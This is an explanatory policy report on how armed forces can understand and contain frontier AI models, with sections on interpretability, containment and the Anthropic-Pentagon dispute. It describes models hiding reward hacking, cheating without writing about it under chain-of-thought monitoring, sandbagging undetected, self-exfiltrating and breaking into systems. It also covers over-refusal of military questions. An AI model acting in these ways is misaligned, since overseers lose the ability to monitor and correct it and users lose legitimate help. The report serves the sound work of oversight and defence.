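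Researchers also often know what they are looking for. Some of the clearest results come from models deliberately trained to misbehave. For example, Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of the software grading it, and to hide this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even when someone asked the model for 17 times 23, and never appeared for a normal model. However, the researchers searched for two words they already knew to be relevant. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, describes a competition designed to avoid this problem on its *AI Interpretability* page. One set of teams produces deceptive behaviour in models, and the other has to find it without knowing in advance what it is.

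### Reading the chain of thought

If an officer asked the model whether it had relied on the manifest, its answer would be weak evidence. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one. The attribution graph instead showed that one set of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit.

The chain of thought is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, because the model writes it before the answer and can use it to reach the answer. A model that can't solve a long problem in one step has to write down intermediate results, which a person or a second model can read. Models have sometimes written there that they intended to cheat. Reading this text requires no special tools, but the developer has to let the customer see it.

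A model's written reasoning can leave out something that influenced its answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases.

Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. OpenAI researchers Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it whenever a monitor found an intention to cheat in its chain of thought. Light pressure helped somewhat, but under more pressure the model kept cheating and stopped writing about it. Cheating without writing about it avoided the penalty and still earned the reward, so the training made the model harder to catch.

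This experiment supports CNAS's earlier warning to buyers. A contract can penalise a supplier when its model falsifies a readiness report, but should not add a penalty because the model first wrote "I could falsify the report". The buyer could also ask the developer to disclose whether it graded the content of the model's reasoning at any point in training.

Avoiding direct pressure on a model's reasoning during training may not be enough to keep it readable. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company says it is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of Astra's reasoning, and it doesn't yet know why the model became harder to monitor during training.

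OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning. Astra often writes little or nothing before it acts, so a monitor has less to read. It can also do much more than Sol without written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, without it, Astra can solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol.

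In some tests the problem remained even when Astra wrote at length. Including the patient's opinion in a health question shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave seemingly independent grounds for them. Astra's final answers disclosed this influence more often than Sol's did, so the answer was sometimes more informative than the reasoning.

Astra also has more control over what it writes. OpenAI gave models arbitrary rules for their reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the rules 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. A model that can follow such rules may also be able to keep incriminating words out of its reasoning. When testers told Astra to underperform without being caught, monitors mostly failed to detect this.

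These results show what Astra can do when instructed more than what it tends to do. OpenAI says Astra is less likely than Sol to break security rules, and found no sign that it can hide long reasoning inside unrelated text, so a complicated plot should still leave traces. Monitors that also saw Astra's actions were far better at catching sabotage, but they were much worse at telling deliberate underperformance from honest mistakes. This weakness is a problem for an intelligence service, because an analyst's model could do harm just by missing things.

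After Astra's release, Gizmodo noted that OpenAI researchers had helped write a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". Some safety experts objected to Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing each token. Fortune (2026) reported that the experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until none of a model's reasoning is visible. OpenAI says it is quite confident that design changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

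An armed force can't do much about this alone. But if it relies on reading the chain of thought, it should measure how well that works on each new model, because a monitor that worked on Sol may miss more on Astra.

### What the Pentagon's research agency wants

DARPA's guide to AI Forge sets out five interpretability challenges, which amount to a list of things the military does not have.

Most current methods show only that a feature was associated with a decision. DARPA wants to know which internal mechanism caused the decision and how that mechanism will behave under stress. For the ship, an investigator would want to predict that the model will make the same mistake about any vessel whose owner has been in the news, and then test this on other ships.

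DARPA also wants to trace failures that develop slowly, without access to the model's internals. For example, an agent might mistake a temporary road closure for a permanent one on its second day of managing fuel deliveries, causing a brigade to run out of fuel at the end of the third week. Today an investigator would have to reconstruct the cause from thousands of logged messages. Since the Pentagon mostly uses commercial models whose parameters it doesn't have, this may be the most practical challenge of the five.

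Explaining even one word of a model's answer is hard, and agents are harder to explain because they set themselves subgoals, call tools and store notes that affect what they do later. DARPA suggests looking for behavioural "fingerprints" that identify common kinds of failure or link strange behaviour to a particular part of training.

Experts who analyse prompts one at a time will never keep up with millions of users, so DARPA wants software that writes explanations automatically and tailors them to each reader's job. DARPA also warns of "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that make people trust a system too much. The software would therefore have to verify its own explanations continuously, which nobody has shown how to do reliably for a frontier model.

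The fifth challenge, which has less to do with explaining a model's behaviour, is how to judge scientific work done by models that surpass human experts, when no person is qualified to tell whether an answer is right.

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* cites a 2025 industry estimate that reliably understanding models' internals could take five to ten years. In the meantime, it recommends that agencies prefer more interpretable models for important work. But it notes that nobody can yet rank models by interpretability, so a procurement officer would have little basis for that preference beyond suppliers' claims.

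### Do explanations improve decisions?

Even an accurate explanation is useful only if it helps someone decide. DARPA studied this in its Explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021. The research teams worked mostly with image classifiers and game-playing agents, and had to test their explanations on people. About 12,700 people took part, according to the programme's retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021).

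People preferred systems that gave explanations, but did not necessarily perform better with them. The retrospective reports that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them, and that the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong, which is encouraging because those are the cases a commander most needs to catch.

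One of the programme's teams, at Oregon State University, had 124 people watch an AI agent play a simple strategy game. Some saw a map of what the agent focused on, others saw bars showing the rewards it predicted, and others saw both or neither. Only the people who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither, though either explanation alone might have looked helpful in a demonstration.

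Research outside the programme was less encouraging. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), people judged reviews and answered law-school entrance questions with an AI's help. When the AI explained its recommendations, people were more likely to accept them, whether or not they were correct, but their final answers were no more accurate than with the recommendations alone.

Average accuracy can improve while the most serious mistakes increase. Suppose a model makes 1,000 assessments, of which 900 are right. Without explanations, analysts accept 90% of the right assessments and 40% of the wrong ones, so they wrongly reject 90 and wrongly accept 40, or 130 mistakes in all. With explanations, they accept 95% of the right assessments and 60% of the wrong ones, so they wrongly reject 45 and wrongly accept 60, or 105 mistakes. A study that counted only total mistakes would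 find an improvement, but if accepting an assessment means boarding a ship, there would be 20 more boardings on false grounds.

Most of these studies used older and simpler systems, and few involved soldiers. Explanations written by language models are far more persuasive than a coloured map over a photograph, so they could well make overtrust worse. A command that wants to add explanations to Maven could test for this by giving them to half its analysts, planting known errors, and counting how many each half accepts.

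### Who could use these methods now?

Testers have the most to gain, since they can spend days on a result and compare what they find inside a model with how it behaves. If a model passes a test without misbehaving, they could repeat the test while suppressing the model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, as Anthropic did, and put less weight on the first result if misbehaviour appears. This requires access to the model's internals. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. The three teams that could examine its parameters and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The successful teams relied on both the training data and the model's internals, so a buyer should ask for access to both.

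Incident investigators are in a similar position, because they have a single answer to explain and can spend weeks on it. After the false report about the Chinese ship, an investigator could have removed each source in turn, asking the chatbot again each time, and then had the developer examine the activations. That works only if the command has kept the exact prompt, documents and settings, and the developer still has that version of the model. Because the Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of release, it should require suppliers to keep old versions for as long as an investigation might need them.

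An intelligence analyst who has an hour can use the simplest method, which is to remove the manifest and ask the model again. Reading the manifest would often be quicker.

An air-defence operator with ten seconds to decide whether a radar track is a missile or an airliner can't use any of these methods unaided. An attribution graph takes hours, and the operator has no time to check whether a written explanation is faithful. A probe is fast enough, but it gives only a number, and the operator can't tell whether that number is reliable in a situation unlike the ones used to train the probe. Someone would have to decide beforehand what number triggers an alarm and what the operator should do when it sounds.

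## How can a force limit the harm a model could do?

Even if nobody can establish that a model is trustworthy, an armed force can limit what the model can access and do. For example, it could let a model that plans air-to-air refuelling propose timetables but not send orders to tanker crews. A bad timetable would then waste a few hours of a planner's time, whereas if the model could also send the orders, the same timetable could leave fighters short of fuel over the sea.

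DARPA wants agent containment to follow a zero-trust principle, which means assuming that the agent may be untrustworthy and building limits that hold even if it is. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, tells national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A force also needs limits that prevent harm, since nobody can undo a strike.

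The most detailed official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. One co-author, the US National Security Agency, is part of the Department of Defense, which is putting frontier models on classified networks. An agent that acts on a classified network would be hard to reconcile with the advice, but the advice isn't binding, and a chatbot that only summarises secret reports is not an agent.

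### Data and permissions

Security engineers try to give each user and program only the access its task requires, a principle known as least privilege. The Australian Signals Directorate's guide describes an agent that installs software patches and can write to files across a company's devices. When someone asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, it installs the patch and deletes the logs, because its permissions allow both. If it could change only the files that patches affect, the deletion would fail. The limit would work equally well whether the attempt resulted from a mistake, a bad objective or a planted instruction.

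Under narrow permissions, somebody has to approve access for each new task, which takes time, and a model that can't see a relevant report will give a worse answer. According to the guide, organisations often grant access too broadly when they design a system. It recommends checking permissions for each action, not just once at start-up, and barring agents from changing their own permissions.

Permissions can't stop a model from misusing access that its job requires. For example, any permissions that let a model rank targets also let it rank them wrongly.

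### Isolated networks

An isolated network has no connection to the internet, so outsiders cannot contact a model on it directly and the model cannot send secrets out. It also guards against self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself to outside computers, where its operators can no longer change it or shut it down. CNAS wrote in March 2026 that self-exfiltration had not been a pressing concern as recently as 2025, because models lacked the skills. It warned that defence and intelligence agencies might face the problem first, since they are the most likely to deploy models with the strongest hacking abilities. Four months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

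Isolation slows a force down. Engineers have to carry each new model version and security patch across the air gap and inspect it, and analysts can't use the model to check today's news. Isolation also doesn't prevent harm inside the network, since an agent cut off from the internet may still be able to reach Maven if the two share a network.

CNAS recommends testing such barriers on the assumption that the model is working against its operators. A red team gets the access the model would have, such as email and code repositories, and looks for ways to do harm that the safeguards would miss. The exercise can reveal gaps before any model finds them, but it will become less informative if models become better at hacking than the team.

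### Why are classification levels a problem for agents?

American forces keep Secret and Top Secret material on different networks. Since the 1970s, many secure computer systems have barred programs with Secret access from reading Top Secret files. They also bar any program that has read Top Secret files from writing to Secret ones, in case it copies Top Secret material into them.

These rules work well for files, because a file can keep its label when a program copies it. But a language model mixes everything it reads. If an agent reads one Top Secret intercept and 30 Secret reports and then writes a summary, nobody can reliably tell from the model's computation which sentences depend on the intercept. Labeling the whole summary Top Secret is safe, but then many of the people who need it can't read it.

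An agent can also reveal secrets through its actions. For example, an agent that has read a Top Secret plan for a raid from a small airfield might order extra fuel for that airfield on a Secret network. The order would quote nothing from the plan, but anyone who saw it might guess that a raid was coming.

A force could run a separate agent at each classification level, but then no agent could combine material from different levels, which is much of the reason for using one. It could also have a person review everything that moves to a lower level, but that person would need to know what the agent had read. DARPA wants researchers to build sandboxes (closed environments that restrict an agent's actions) that provably enforce the boundaries between levels. It describes today's approach as little more than "best practices".

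### Human approval

The Australian Signals Directorate's guide recommends stricter approval for riskier actions. Several AI agents together may approve a moderate-risk action, but a person must also approve a high-risk one. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the guide's examples of actions that need a person's approval: resetting a system, sending data out of a network and deleting critical records.

Sorting actions this way saves time. If an agent takes 500 actions to repair a damaged network and a person spends three minutes reviewing each, approval takes 25 hours. If only 10 actions need approval, it takes half an hour. DARPA also expects that checking every action in advance would be too slow at scale, and suggests monitoring the less risky ones without making the agent wait.

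Sorting actions by their stakes can go wrong because the stakes depend on the situation. Restarting a radar's computer is routine maintenance on most days but dangerous during an air raid. Approval prevents harm only if the approver is able and willing to refuse.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The system's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that two of the 11 engagements in which American units fired, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist, investigated the human side of the incidents for the Army.

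Nearly everything in the sky was friendly. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. Because there were so few real targets, the two mistaken shootdowns of friendly aircraft made up nearly a fifth of the engagements. Measured against all coalition flights, the error rate was about one in 20,000, which would look excellent in most tests.

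Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. After the Tornado was lost, commanders tried to add a human check by leaving the batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*).

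This check failed with the F/A-18. Radar interference produced a false track, which the software reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. He either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, where readying a launcher was the same as ordering it to fire, so he approved the shot without realising it. The interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 while searching for the nonexistent missile.

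The Army had trained its Patriot crews to trust the software. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied. Operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but Hawley found that the crews' training had not included this information.

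The job itself was also hard to do well. The general who asked for the investigation described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to stay vigilant through long periods when nothing happens. He says officials often accept little more than a "warm body" at the console as meeting a requirement for human control, and that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

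Even more attentive crews would have lacked information. The Defense Science Board found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and that a battery could be isolated, with weak links to other air-defence units.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get authorisation, so the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, there were no more missiles to stop. Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm a crew that had to approve each shot. The Defense Science Board also thought the automatic protocol suited heavy attacks, but it recommended more operator control in complicated airspace like Iraq's.

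Human judgement can also fail. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. They believed the airliner was descending towards them, although the ship's own data showed it climbing. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a university study of air defence, covers this case alongside the Patriot shootdowns.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which 80 students monitored gauges in a simulated flight. Half of them had a computer aid that prompted them to act and was usually right. When the aid missed a problem, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though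 the gauges contradicted it.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. Accountability may do more to reduce it. In an experiment by Skitka and colleagues, students made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions, though results from students may not hold for air-defence officers.

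Knowing a little about AI may make automation bias worse. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short training course could therefore make some officers more trusting of AI.

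None of these experiments tested trained targeting staff with a frontier model. Kane and Chaudhry worry that people will defer even more to such models, because the recommendations are articulate and come with precise coordinates and priorities.

### How much can reviewers check?

Even a sceptical reviewer needs time to check each target. The 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war average about 42 an hour. The public record does not show how many people reviewed them, or for how long. Planners had probably examined many of the targets before the war, so the time pressure on reviewers may have been lower than in the following example.

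Suppose a proper check takes 30 minutes, in which a reviewer compares recent images, looks for nearby schools and hospitals, and reads the original reports. With 12 reviewers on duty, the share of targets they can check properly is

(12 × 60) / (42 × 30) = 720 / 1,260 ≈ 57%.

If the reviewers look at every target instead, they have about 17 minutes for each. If AI doubles the flow to 84 targets an hour and the force adds no reviewers, they can either check 29% of the targets properly or spend less than nine minutes on each. To check the original 42 targets an hour properly, the force would need 21 reviewers on duty at all times, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts.

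The reviewers could also divide their time unequally. If 15 of the 42 targets are near civilians, they could spend 30 minutes on each of those and 10 minutes on each of the other 27, which uses all 720 minutes available. But they would first have to identify those 15, and anyone who missed the note about the Iranian school while sorting the targets would have put the school in the ten-minute group.

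### Logs

A log records what an agent read, wrote and did. It helps investigators find the cause of any damage and engineers undo it, but it doesn't prevent the action. The Australian Signals Directorate's guide recommends recording an agent's internal steps as well as its inputs and outputs, and keeping agents where they can't write to the logs. According to TechInformed, the guide also calls for organisations to hold any request to delete a log until a person approves it.

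Keeping logs takes much less work than reading them. An agent that acts every 10 seconds produces 8,640 log entries a day, and 100 such agents produce 864,000. An auditor who reads one entry every 10 seconds for eight hours a day gets through 2,880, so reading every entry would take 300 auditors.

DARPA suggests statistical auditing, which means checking a sample. A sample can measure a common fault but will usually miss a rare one. For example, three auditors could read a random 1% of the entries. If 5,000 entries are faulty, they will find about 50 of them. If only five are faulty, the chance of finding even one is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%.

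Even a complete reading might not show who or what was responsible. According to the guide, investigators may struggle to find which agent caused an error when several share a task, and tools may act outside the part of the system that the logs cover.

### Stopping an agent while it works

Runtime intervention means correcting or stopping an agent during a task. DARPA lists several possible methods, including overriding the agent's instructions, taking away a tool, and activation steering, which changes the numbers inside the model to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Taking away a tool doesn't require access to the model's internals, but activation steering does, and the Pentagon mostly lacks that access for commercial models.

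Intervention works best when harm builds up gradually. If an agent changes a firewall rule every two seconds and a monitor needs 30 seconds to recognise a problem, the agent makes about 15 bad changes before it is stopped, and engineers can reverse them. If its first bad action sends a secret plan abroad, stopping it 30 seconds later achieves little.

A faster monitor has less evidence, so it tends to raise more false alarms, and each one interrupts work. Pausing an agent can also do harm. If it stops halfway through moving a headquarters to a new network, half the staff may be unable to communicate. DARPA therefore wants ways to steer an agent back to its task, or pause it, without disrupting a fast-moving operation.

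DARPA also wants models that recognise the limits of their competence and stop to ask for guidance. Such models would need fewer interventions, but relying on a model to stop itself is a poor safeguard against misalignment, because it depends on the model behaving as intended.

### When the model is off

A commander is more likely to switch off a suspect model if the unit can work without it. The Australian Signals Directorate's guide recommends that systems keep partly working when a component fails, and that engineers be able to restore an earlier version. By default, an uncertain agent should stop and refer the matter to a person. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also asks government bodies to have kill switches that halt agents quickly.

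Stopping a system can be dangerous. An agent that formats memos can stop for a week without much harm, but if missile-defence software stops during an attack, the missiles may get through. Such a system needs a simpler backup version or a trained crew that can take over at once.

A fallback costs money in peacetime because the force has to maintain older software and practise with it. Skills fade without practice, as the Patriot officers' did. Maven has already replaced several older data-analysis systems, so its users may have less to fall back on.

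A supplier might also switch a model off. Under the White House memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects a force from losing a model during a war, but it also prevents a developer who discovers a dangerous fault from repairing it remotely without permission. The government therefore has to be able to act quickly on a warning.

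### Should a force buy from more than one developer?

CNAS advises agencies that use AI for sensitive purposes to consider buying from at least two independent developers. A second supplier limits how many users a single fault can affect. A second model can also check the first one's work, but CNAS considers this reliable only if the second is competitive with the first and independent of it. Developers also use different alignment techniques, and nobody knows which will work best.

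The White House memorandum likewise criticises "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and tells agencies to bring in models from several. The Department ran into this problem when a dispute with Anthropic meant it had to move its classified work off Claude. Keeping two suppliers takes more work, because each model needs separate security approvals and tests.

Models that make independent errors are harder to obtain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among three wrong options. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al.,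 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, and that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves.

If two models each misidentify 5% of ships and their errors are independent, both will misidentify the same ship 0.25% of the time. If each model misidentifies half of the ships that the other gets wrong, that figure rises to 2.5%, ten times as many. A reviewer who treats agreement between the models as confirmation would then miss far more errors than they would expect if they assumed the errors were independent.

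These studies measured mistakes on test questions, not misalignment or compromise. If a foreign agent tampers with one developer's training, another developer's model will probably not have the same backdoor, so comparing the two could expose it. A poisoned web page could affect both models, because developers train on much of the same public text. A second supplier is therefore most useful as a replacement and as a check for faults that arose inside one company. To check a fact that both models may have wrong, such as who owns an obscure ship, an analyst needs another source of information more than a second model.

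### The access that makes a model useful

According to CNAS, organisations generally limit the data intelligence models can access, don't let planning models carry out decisions, and isolate cyber agents. Each limit makes the model less useful. An intelligence model could find more connections with access to more files, a planning model could save more time if it were connected to command systems, and a cyber agent would be most effective on the open internet.

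The Australian Signals Directorate's guide recommends widening an agent's access in stages and withdrawing it after failures. This spreads the risk over time, but the agent could still do the most harm in the stages where it is most useful.

Restricting a model's access slows a force's work only a little if the model is weak, but a great deal if it is strong, because a strong model could do much more with the extra access. This explains the growing pressure to relax the restrictions. A commander who keeps them sees the slower work every day, but may never see the harm they prevent.

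## Who decides what a military model will and will not do?

Permissions and isolated networks limit what a model can reach. Someone also has to decide which requests it should carry out within those limits. A contract can forbid an armed force from using the model for certain purposes, and training can make the model itself refuse. The Pentagon and Anthropic disputed for most of 2026 who sets these restrictions.

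### The same request from a soldier and a stranger

Developers train commercial models to serve the general public, so the models learn to refuse some requests that soldiers have good reason to make. An army engineer who searches cars at a checkpoint needs to know where militants hide explosives. A model should answer the engineer but refuse a stranger who types the same words, and it usually can't check who is asking or with what authority.

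Authority also varies from task to task. An officer planning a landing may ask for fake radio messages that suggest the troops will land somewhere else, but has no authority to order a false report to Congress. CNAS raised this problem for deception and also applies it to rule-breaking, since a model may have to break a rule in an authorised setting without doing so elsewhere. A model's habits can spread from one setting to another, as they did in Anthropic's reward-hacking experiments.

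### How developers write rules into a model

A model specification sets out how a developer's models should behave and whose instructions they should follow when instructions conflict. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then the instructions of whoever built the application, then the user's requests. It gives no authority to text that the model merely reads, such as a web page.

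The developer's top rule for a military model might forbid helping anyone with biological weapons. The armed force, whose instructions rank below the developer's, might tell the model that everyone on its network is a bomb-disposal engineer. The model would then explain how a detonator works but refuse a request for a dangerous virus. If a captured document contained an order to delete files, the model would ignore the order. But an intruder who logged in with an engineer's stolen password would get the same answers as the engineer.

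Developers have to train a model to follow written rules. They generate many situations, let the model respond, and have people or another model grade the responses against the document. Training then makes the well-graded responses more likely. For military work, useful examples would come in pairs that differ only in authorisation, such as fake radio messages meant for the enemy and fake messages meant for the officer's own headquarters. Even then, the tendency the model learns may generalise badly. For example, it could learn that deception is acceptable whenever a prompt contains military jargon.

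Outsiders can't tell which rules military models follow. When Anthropic published its constitution in January 2026, it said the document covered its general-access models and that some specialised models did not fully fit it. Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, is presumably one of these specialised models.

### How often do models refuse military questions?

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on 221 questions written by US Army veterans. The veterans chose questions that soldiers commonly ask and that a model was likely to refuse.

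Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest refusal rate, at 98.2% of the questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 95.2%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.3%, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 45.1% each, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 25.8%. Some models dodged questions instead of refusing them. MiniMax M2 gave vague answers or changed the subject 21.3% of the time. Military training did not necessarily reduce refusals. EdgeRunner 20B, a military model built on one of OpenAI's open models, refused 96.7% of the questions, almost the same share as the model it was built on.

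The researchers then altered EdgeRunner 20B to suppress its refusals. It answered 69.5% of the questions, up from 3.0%, and its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2%. When they raised the answer rate to 93%, scores fell by about 14% on military tasks (a score of 70 would drop to about 60) and by 5.6% on general ones. A version that answered about 80% of the veterans' questions did 16% worse on questions about the C-130 transport aircraft, but no worse on one set about combat medicine. The researchers looked for a pattern in the new mistakes and found none. An armed force that suppresses refusals this way may therefore get more answers but also more wrong ones, in subjects it can't predict.

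All the researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models. They conclude that armed forces need models designed for military use from the ground up, the kind their employer wants to sell. This commercial interest is no reason to doubt the measurements, but the veterans' questions remain private, so outsiders can't easily judge how ordinary the questions are.

The refusal rates also don't show how often soldiers meet a refusal in normal work, because the veterans picked questions likely to provoke one. Models rarely refused Johns and colleagues' questions about the law of war. A version built for government customers may also refuse much less than the public versions FitzGerald and colleagues tested. FitzGerald's team would keep many safety behaviours and remove only those that stop soldiers from carrying out a mission.

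### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed public account of how one developer limited military use of its model. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department were looser than its commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. The Department did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time, and it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

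In autumn 2025 the Department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, the Department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic, as a company essential to national security, to supply Claude without restrictions.

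Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Department to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth formally issued it on 3 March under two separate laws. Negotiations continued, and on 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the designation, told Amodei by email that "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal. Vincent reported that in May the Department signed its agreements with eight other companies, allowing "lawful operational use" of their AI on classified networks.

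### Anthropic's case

On weapons, Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough. He told Michael in January that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing the Department's expertise in running operations. Suppose a model mistakes surrendering soldiers for attacking ones once in 1,000 cases. A person who approves each shot may catch the error, but an autonomous weapon would fire on the soldiers. A use can therefore be lawful in principle even if a model cannot do it safely.

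On surveillance, he argued instead that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency that lawfully obtained location records for millions of people might have only enough analysts to study a few hundred of them, but with a model it could study them all.

Anthropic also stressed that it was asking for little. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

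The argument about weapons would be stronger if Anthropic had published an error rate, and it will no longer apply if models become reliable enough. The argument about surveillance could still apply however much the models improve, because it depends on what a private company thinks the law should forbid.

### The Department's case

Hegseth objected that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In his view, those decisions belong to the president and the voters who elected him. Michael made a practical version of the same objection. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits, which a commander under missile attack would not have time to do. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond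 its usage policy.

Michael's memo also warned of "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, because the company has no access to a model once it is deployed. Government lawyers argued instead that Anthropic could secretly train its own "moral and policy judgments" into a model before delivering it.

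Anthropic's own experiment with hidden triggers showed that this is technically possible. But any other developer could do the same, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The Department's remaining objection was that it did not trust Anthropic.

Michael still describes the limits as broad. On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His account is hard to reconcile with the court's finding that only two restrictions remained in dispute, though he may have been describing older terms.

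### Two courts, two answers

Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising it. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in the law behind this designation, which covers only sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The Department remained free to choose another supplier.

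Anthropic challenged the second designation, made under a 2018 procurement law known as FASCSA, in the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the judges refused to suspend it. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference in military buying during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" during oral argument.

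On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), explains that the majority found it reasonable for the Department to fear that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, and evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would breach its terms. The majority held that FASCSA, unlike the law in the California case, does not require malicious intent, but the dissenting judge thought it did.

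Lin had described similar incidents very differently. The researchers worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic fixed the problem. In the military incident, an Anthropic executive talking to a contractor had questioned Claude's use in an operation, and Amodei then told the Department that the company had no objection.

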